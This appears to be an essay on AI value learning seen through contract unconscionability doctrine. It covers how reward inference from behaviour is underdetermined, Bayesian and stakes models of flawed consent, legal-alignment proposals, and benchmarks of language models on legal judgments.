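
Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person in two parts. The *reward function* *R* records how much she values each possible result. The *planner* *p* covers everything about how she turns her wants into actions, including her biases and false beliefs. Together they produce a *policy* π, a list of what she would do in every situation. In symbols, *p*(*R*) = π. The learner is given only π and has to infer *p* and *R* from it.

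A one-line proof shows that any policy is compatible with any reward function, because some planner would produce that policy regardless of what the person wants. For example, there are at least four possible explanations for why Henrietta Charley signed for a $200 loan at 1,147 percent interest.

| What Charley wants | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| This loan, on exactly these terms | Perfectly | Signs |
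| Cheap cash for a short time | Sensibly, but she believes the store's description of the cost | Signs |
| To avoid this loan above all else | She always picks the option she likes least | Signs |
| Nothing in particular | She signs whatever is in front of her | Signs |

The bottom two rows are absurd, but they fit the signature as well as the others do. Watching Charley for longer would not eliminate them, because the proof assumes that the learner already knows what she would do in every situation.

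Scientists often deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not work here, at least if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Once the policy is known, "Charley values doing whatever she does" takes very little extra code. An explanation in which she hates everything she chooses is about as short as the sensible one, because it only adds a minus sign to both her wants and her way of choosing. A realistic account would probably be longer than the absurd ones, since it has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim only informally.

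People regularly recognize each other's mistakes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn by observing behavior. A value learner needs these normative assumptions too, and the procedural half of unconscionability suggests one.

### Comparing a clear form with a blurred one

The print quality of a loan form plausibly affects how well people understand the loan but not what they want from it. If so, a learner can compare the choices people make with clear print and with poor print.

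Suppose a lender offers the same loan to 2,000 customers and tosses a coin to decide who gets a clear form and who gets a blurred one. Of the 1,000 people who get the clear form, 300 sign, compared with 700 of the 1,000 who get the blurred form. Because the forms were assigned at random, the two groups probably want much the same things. If people choose well with the clear form, and the blur doesn't deter anyone who would otherwise have signed, then about 400 of the 700 would have refused a form they could read. The learner can't identify those 400, but it should not treat a signature on the blurred form as good evidence of approval.

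Bertrand and Morse's experiment was a real comparison of this kind, and payday loan customers borrowed less after seeing the fees in dollars. But concluding that some customers had been misjudging the cost requires assuming that the information improved their choices without changing what they wanted.

The behavior itself does not establish this, as an appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper makes clear. They consider a feature of a situation that changes only how a person acts, with manipulative advertising as one example. Three explanations of the change survive, which would look like this for the loan forms:

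- People want the same things with either form, and the blur stops them from choosing well.
- The blur changes what people want, and they choose perfectly with both forms.
- The blur changes what people want and also stops them from choosing well, but by luck they sign what they now want.

The results rule out only the idea that people want the same things and choose perfectly with both forms. Hardly anyone believes that blurred print gives people a taste for expensive loans, but a learner can't rule this out from the signatures, so it has to start with the assumption that the print doesn't change what people want. It also has to assume that people choose better when they can read the form, because the signatures are consistent with the opposite.

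Both assumptions are safe for fine print but less so for some other facts that courts treat as procedural. A charming salesman who spends an evening in a customer's kitchen may hide the price of a freezer and also lead her to genuinely want it. If she buys from him but would not have bought from a catalog, a value learner cannot simply attribute the difference to error.

### Setting aside choices that people misunderstood

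The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a similar method that does not try to recover hidden preferences. They describe a choice by the available options and an *ancillary condition*, a feature that may affect what people choose but should not matter to someone evaluating the result, such as how a seller presents information. Roughly, one option counts as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If she chooses differently under different ancillary conditions, the method leaves the two options unranked.

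This respects people's choices but can leave many questions open. Bernheim and Rangel therefore propose discarding choices made when the person was wrong about what the options were. In their example, someone picks one option after hearing both described, but the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room turns out to have been dark, they would follow the choice he made after hearing the descriptions. They define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation that conflicts with choices made in non-suspect ones.

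Evangelina Yanez Fuentes's blurred page closely resembles the dark room. On this approach, a learner would discard her signature as evidence of her preference about arbitration, but it would not record the signature as a mistake. To do so, it would need a conflicting choice that she made under better conditions, and she never had the chance to make one.

Evidence for discarding a choice can come from outside the choice. Bernheim and Rangel suggest testing what the person knew, or asking whether she now thinks she misunderstood. Judges already hear such evidence, as when Gloria James testified about what she had expected to repay. Where people disagree about whether a situation is suspect, an analyst can work out the answer with and without the choice made in it. A value learner could do the same and report when its conclusion depends on a disputed choice.

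They would also discard a choice if the person forecast its consequences wrongly or had been slow to learn from experience. Both grounds might apply to James, since she remembered repaying her earlier loans faster than she had.

The test helps much less with someone who sees her options accurately but wants different things at different times, like the borrower who plans to repay and then renews her loan on payday. Bernheim and Rangel object to letting her settle the conflict herself, for instance by asking whether she would like help keeping to her plan. She would be answering in advance, so her answer cannot show that choices made in advance deserve more weight than choices made on the day. The same objection applies to treating Harry Kakavas's self-exclusion orders as the final word on his gambling. The objection seems correct, but it would be much weaker if the borrower also said, as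 she renewed the loan on payday, that she wished she were not doing it.

### Why a lack of options is different

The law treats a lack of options as procedural, but a learner should not discard a choice because of it. The customer locked out on a freezing night understood that she could pay four times the usual price or stay outside. With five locksmiths nearby, she would have hired a cheaper one. The same preferences explain both choices, since in each case she wants to get indoors and to pay as little as possible.

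People choose differently when the form is blurred even though their options are the same, which suggests that something has gone wrong. In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, the blur is an ancillary condition. Changing the number of locksmiths changes the options themselves, so a different choice in that case is no sign of error.

Discarding her choice would also discard the fact that she would rather pay the high price than freeze. An AI assistant without that fact might refuse the same locksmith the next time she was locked out. It should keep the choice and record her alternatives, so that it does not conclude she is happy to pay that much in general. The same goes for the decision of Lindsay Kobelt's customers to use book-up.

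A value learner would have difficulty using the test because it often lacks information about the alternatives to a bargain, as the judges did in Ora Lee Williams's case.

Courts use "oppression" both for pressure that makes a contract harder to understand and for pressure that makes refusing it worse. The dealership hurried Fuentes, which reduced her chance of understanding the page and is therefore a reason to doubt her signature. The ultimatum in Thorne v. Kennedy mainly changed what would happen if the woman refused to sign. A ruling that reports only "a high degree of oppression" doesn't show which of these happened, so a learner would need to go back to the facts.

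### Updating the odds of a flawed choice

Even with the right facts, a learner has to decide how much weight to give them. In an illustrative *evidence model*, a judge or a learner uses Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example of the freezer buyers, to estimate the probability that a choice was flawed. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose 5 percent of signatures come from flawed choices, so the odds that a choice is flawed are 1 to 19. A form has a serious procedural defect, such as illegible print, that is ten times as likely when the choice is flawed as when it is sound. That raises the odds to 10 to 19, or about 34 percent. The terms are also somewhat harsh, which is twice as likely when the choice is flawed. That raises the odds to 20 to 19, or about 51 percent.

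| Evidence counted | Odds of a flawed choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Process | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| Process and terms | 20 to 19 | 51% |
| Process twice, with no evidence from the terms | 100 to 19 | 84% |

The last row shows the effect of counting illegible print against both the process and the terms, as the trial judge in Fuentes's case did. Counting it twice raises the probability from 34 to 84 percent without any new information about the signer or the contract.

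A subtler version of the error is harder to avoid. The model multiplies by two for the harsh terms, which is right only if they add evidence beyond the illegible print. If harsh terms nearly always accompany illegible print, whether or not the signer chose well, finding them on an illegible form adds almost nothing, and the probability should stay near 34 percent. This may be a real problem, since judges in DiMatteo and Rich's sample usually found the two kinds of defect together.

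Some procedural facts should hardly change the odds that a choice was flawed. People constantly sign contracts of adhesion, whether they choose well or badly, so a take-it-or-leave-it form is about as likely in either case. A learner that multiplied the odds by ten for every contract of adhesion would find flawed choices almost everywhere.

The evidence model does not explain why most courts say they need both parts of the test. In the model, the two parts can add to each other, but neither is necessary. If a judge acts whenever a flaw is more likely than not, evidence that is 20 times more likely with a flawed choice is enough by itself, whether it comes from the process or the price.

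### Weighing the chance of a flaw against the harm

A *stakes model* comes closer to the legal test. In this model, the court intervenes when the probability that the choice was flawed, multiplied by the harm that enforcing the contract would do to the signer, is greater than the harm of intervening. The harm of intervening includes the trouble of a lawsuit and the damage done when people cannot rely on signatures. Suppose it is 100, in dollars or any other unit.

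| Probability of a flawed choice | Harm needed before the court acts |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 100 |
| 90% | More than about 111 |
| 51% | More than about 195 |
| 34% | More than about 290 |
| 20% | More than 500 |
| 5% | More than 2,000 |
| 0% | No amount is enough |

Multiplying the two parts creates a sliding scale, so the worse the process, the less harm a court needs to find before it acts. Both parts are still necessary, because the product is zero if either part is zero. The court leaves a clause alone if enforcing it does no harm, however badly the company handled the signing, and also if the choice was certainly sound, however great the harm. Justice Wiley's hypothetical judge, who added points for process and terms, needed a separate rule that each score be at least 1, but a judge who multiplies does not.

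The stakes model also helps with a puzzle from Williams. Judge Wright's opinion used a harsh clause in several ways, and it was unclear how many of them were legitimate. In this model, a clause can properly count once as evidence that the signer did not understand it and once as the measure of what she stands to lose, because those are different quantities. The mistake is to count the clause twice as evidence, for example by inferring unequal power from it and a lack of consent from the unequal power, then inferring a lack of consent directly from the clause as well.

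Counting the same evidence twice can change the result. Suppose a clause would do harm of 200, and the procedural evidence puts the probability of a flaw at about 34 percent. Multiplying the two gives about 69, so the court should enforce the clause. If the judge counts the fine print twice and reaches a probability of 84 percent, the product is about 168 and the court should not enforce it.

A value learner has one advantage over a court, because it can often raise the matter before anyone signs. If the burden of asking a question is only 2, asking is worthwhile whenever the probability of a flaw times the harm is greater than 2. At a 5 percent chance of a flaw, the learner should check with the person if the possible harm is more than 40, whereas a court with a burden of 100 would wait for harm above 2,000. The college in Productivity Partners used to make a similar check by telephoning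 new students to ask whether they wanted the course.

The difficulty is measuring the harm. Judging how much a clause hurts Fuentes requires knowing how much more she values a jury than a private hearing, which is what a value learner is supposed to discover. Its reasoning is circular if it needs an estimate of harm to identify flawed choices and uses those choices to work out what people value.

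Researchers can avoid the problem in a simulation by deciding in advance what each side wants. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026), language models play a supplier and a customer who negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out over several weeks. The program specifies the customer's budget, her delivery needs and the value of what she consumes, so the researchers can calculate whether a contract benefits both sides. In one setting with very unpredictable conditions, only 3 of 9 pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both. Nobody could do the same calculation for Fuentes and the car dealership, because her reward function hasn't been specified.

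The circularity is less serious when almost any view of a person's interests gives the same answer. Whatever Charley wanted the $200 for, she was better off owing less for the same loan. A learner could try a range of plausible interests and act only if the harm is large under nearly all of them. That would probably catch her loan and the $900 freezers. It would not catch arbitration clauses or unusual purchases, so the learner would have to ask about those.

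### Refusing to help with exploitation

Both models treat a ruling as partly a judgment about the signer. The philosopher and law professor Seana Shiffrin argues that a ruling need not judge the signer at all. Critics often call unconscionability doctrine paternalistic because the court overrides an adult's decision for her own good. In *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000), Shiffrin replies that the court may have a different motive. Enforcing a contract means using public power on behalf of one party, and a community can reasonably refuse to use its power to help one person exploit another.

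On her account, paternalism involves substituting your own judgment for someone else's, on a matter that is properly theirs, because you think yours is better. A judge can refuse to assist exploitation without thinking his judgment is better than the exploited person's. If a man buys a widow's piano for $5 when she is desperate for cash, his neighbor may refuse to help him carry it home, even while believing that the widow made the best decision available to her.

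This fits several of the cases well. It explains how the High Court of Australia could protect the woman in Thorne v. Kennedy, who understood the agreement and had good reasons to sign. It also explains why that court considered what Crown's staff knew about Kakavas, even though their knowledge revealed little about what he wanted.

The theory explains remedies less well. A court that only declines to help would leave the money where it is, but the New Mexico court ordered lenders to give some back. One possible reply is that the lenders had collected the money under contracts they expected the courts to enforce, so letting them keep it would still be a kind of help. This is plausible, but it stretches the idea of refusing assistance quite far.

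Another objection is that a judge has to decide whether a bargain is exploitative before refusing to assist it. That usually requires some view of how badly the bargain treats the weaker party, so the problem of measuring harm remains. A well-meant refusal can also hurt borrowers if lenders respond by leaving the market. Shiffrin answers the charge of disrespect but did not set out to show that borrowers end up better off.

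If Shiffrin is right, a court's refusal to enforce a contract may show only that the court was unwilling to help the other side. A developer training a value learner on rulings could therefore be wrong to label every such contract as one the signer did not really want. Courts refused enforcement outright in eight of the thirteen cases compared earlier, and only five of those eight had strong evidence of misunderstanding. The other three include Thorne, where the woman understood the agreement, and Discover Bank, where the court was protecting the public. Labeling every enforced contract as a sound choice would be no better, since Kakavas lost his case although he may well have misjudged his chances of winning at the casino.

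Labels also vary with the person who supplies them. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes training some models on the past rulings of individual judges and another on similar cases from many judges, then comparing their predictions to test whether a case would come out differently before a different judge. The study uses models because real judges are reluctant to take part in such an experiment. If outcomes do depend on the judge, a system trained on rulings learns partly about the judges. This problem adds to outcome bias and the absence of the many disputes that never reach a court.

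A developer would do better to use the findings of fact. The opinion in James's case records what she believed she would repay, what the manager typed into his computer and how long her earlier loans had lasted. A learner could use these facts without adopting the judge's view of whether the loan was unconscionable.

### Law as a source of values for AI

Some researchers are more optimistic about what AI developers can learn from law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys proposals for designing AI systems to follow legal rules and to borrow legal methods of reasoning. One coauthor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, wrote the California opinion on CashCall's loans when he was a judge.

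They identify three ways to use law. Developers can make systems comply with legal rules, adapt methods of legal interpretation to guide how systems apply their own principles, or model relationships between AI systems and people on legal structures, such as a duty of loyalty like a trustee's. Their main reason for turning to law is its legitimacy. They argue that most current training methods make systems follow policies written by companies or satisfy the preferences that individual users reveal. Democratic lawmaking is at least meant to be public and accountable, and judges have to give reasons.

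They describe compliance with law as a "lower bound", a minimum that other methods should build on. Unconscionability works quite well in that role. An AI system that sells loans could learn from the New Mexico case not to quote a false daily price or withhold the repayment schedule. It would not need to know what any particular borrower wants, because the rule concerns the seller's conduct. A value learner that uses the same cases to find out what the borrower wanted needs more information from them.

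In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares judges with AI models. A judge draws on precedent and a model on its training data, and both have to extend past patterns to new situations. When several extensions fit the past equally well, the judge turns to principles such as justice or fairness, and alignment researchers try to give models principles for the same purpose. Caputo discusses two theories of how judges should do this. Ronald Dworkin thought judges should look for the principles that best justify the law as a whole. Cass Sunstein emphasized reasoning by analogy between cases, which lets people agree on a result without agreeing on the theory behind it.

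Unconscionability looks like a good example of what Sunstein had in mind. Judges who think the doctrine protects consent, judges who think it prevents exploitation and judges who care about the public interest could all refuse to enforce James's loan. This kind of agreement is useful to a court that has to decide a case soon. It is less useful to a value learner, which can't tell from the ruling which of the three values produced it. To distinguish them, the learner would need cases where the values lead to different rulings, such as that of a borrower who understood everything and signed because she was desperate.

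Another reason for caution is that contract law generally does not try to discover what people privately want. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) recommends the law's idea of reasonable behavior as a goal for AI research and illustrates it with contract cases. In one, Embry v. Hargadine, McKittrick Dry Goods (1907), an employee said he would leave unless the company renewed his contract. The president told him to go ahead with his work and not to worry, but later said he had not meant to renew it. The court held that the president's words were binding if a reasonable person would have taken them as a promise.

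This rule makes sense for people who have to rely on each other's words, but a learner trained on it would learn what a person led others to believe, which may differ from what he wanted. Unconscionability is an exception to the rule, though even there the signer's actual state of mind is only part of the inquiry.

Training on contracts has a similar drawback. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) considers using language models to infer what the parties to an incomplete contract intended. It suggests that, for consumer contracts, this is not obviously worse than the usual mixture of hunches and surveys. It also notes that existing contracts shape consumers' expectations. If every phone company bans class actions, customers may come to expect the ban, and a model trained on thousands of phone contracts will predict it. Neither the expectation nor the prediction shows that customers would choose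 the ban if they had a real alternative.

### How language models judge legal questions

A developer might skip the rulings and ask a language model directly whether a person chose badly. There seems to be no published test of language models on unconscionability, although one could easily have gone unnoticed in such a fast-growing field. The closest work concerns related legal judgments.

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 language models with human participants on 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. The models' answers generally tracked the humans' answers but were more uniform, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. They also tended to give answers more favorable to governments and corporations.

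Each of these differences would matter for unconscionability, because the doctrine is a flexible standard and most of the disputes are between a company and a customer or employee. Even close agreement with ordinary people would not be entirely reassuring. Roseanna Sommers found that most people think a deceived person has still consented, so a model that copied their judgments might hold a customer to a contract she had misunderstood because of a lie.

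In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested more directly whether sympathy would sway a model. They gave OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to American federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported him. Sympathy had influenced the judges, but it did not sway the model, which followed precedent. Indifference to sympathy might keep a model from treating every poor borrower as a victim. Following precedent would help it less in unconscionability cases than in a field with clearer rules.

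Other tests suggest that knowing the law and judging a case are different skills. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for the Polish tribunal that hears appeals about public contracts. The models did reasonably well on the knowledge test, but none passed the part that required a written judgment. When other models graded the answers, their marks often differed from the official examiners' marks. These results are about a year old and AI has improved quickly, so newer models may well do better.

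Readers can also mistake good writing in a judicial opinion for a correct decision. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), respondents rated judgments drafted by chatbots above human ones on several dimensions, including comprehensiveness. The study concerned drafting, so it does not show that the chatbots would have reached the right result.

A model's confidence also matters, because the stakes model depends on a probability. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) includes questions on Indian contract law, among them one about a contract that a person of unsound mind makes during a lucid interval. Its scoring singles out wrong answers with a confidence score above 9. A learner that was 90 percent sure of a flaw when it should have been 20 percent sure would intervene over a harm of 112, when it should intervene only over a harm above 500.

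Two sets of test questions are closer to the subject. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) evaluated 20 models on 162 legal tasks, one of which is to classify clauses in online terms of service that may be unfair. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used German contract clauses, some legally void, to check whether models tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. The models tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. A learner that asked such a model whether a clause is void, and then whether it is valid, could therefore get "no" both times.

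The unfair-terms task and the German set both consist only of clauses. They can test judgments about terms, but they contain nothing about how someone came to sign, such as whether the form was folded, the signature was hurried or the customer had nowhere else to go.

A test of the whole doctrine would need short stories about a signing that vary the print, the terms and the available alternatives separately. It should also ask the model both whether a court ought to enforce the contract and whether the signer would have agreed to a clear version of it. The answers should sometimes differ. The locksmith's customer would have agreed to the price on any form, even if a court ought to reduce it. Fuentes might have refused an even-handed arbitration clause that a court ought to enforce. A model that always gave the same answer to both questions would be a poor guide to what people want, even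 if it predicted every ruling correctly.
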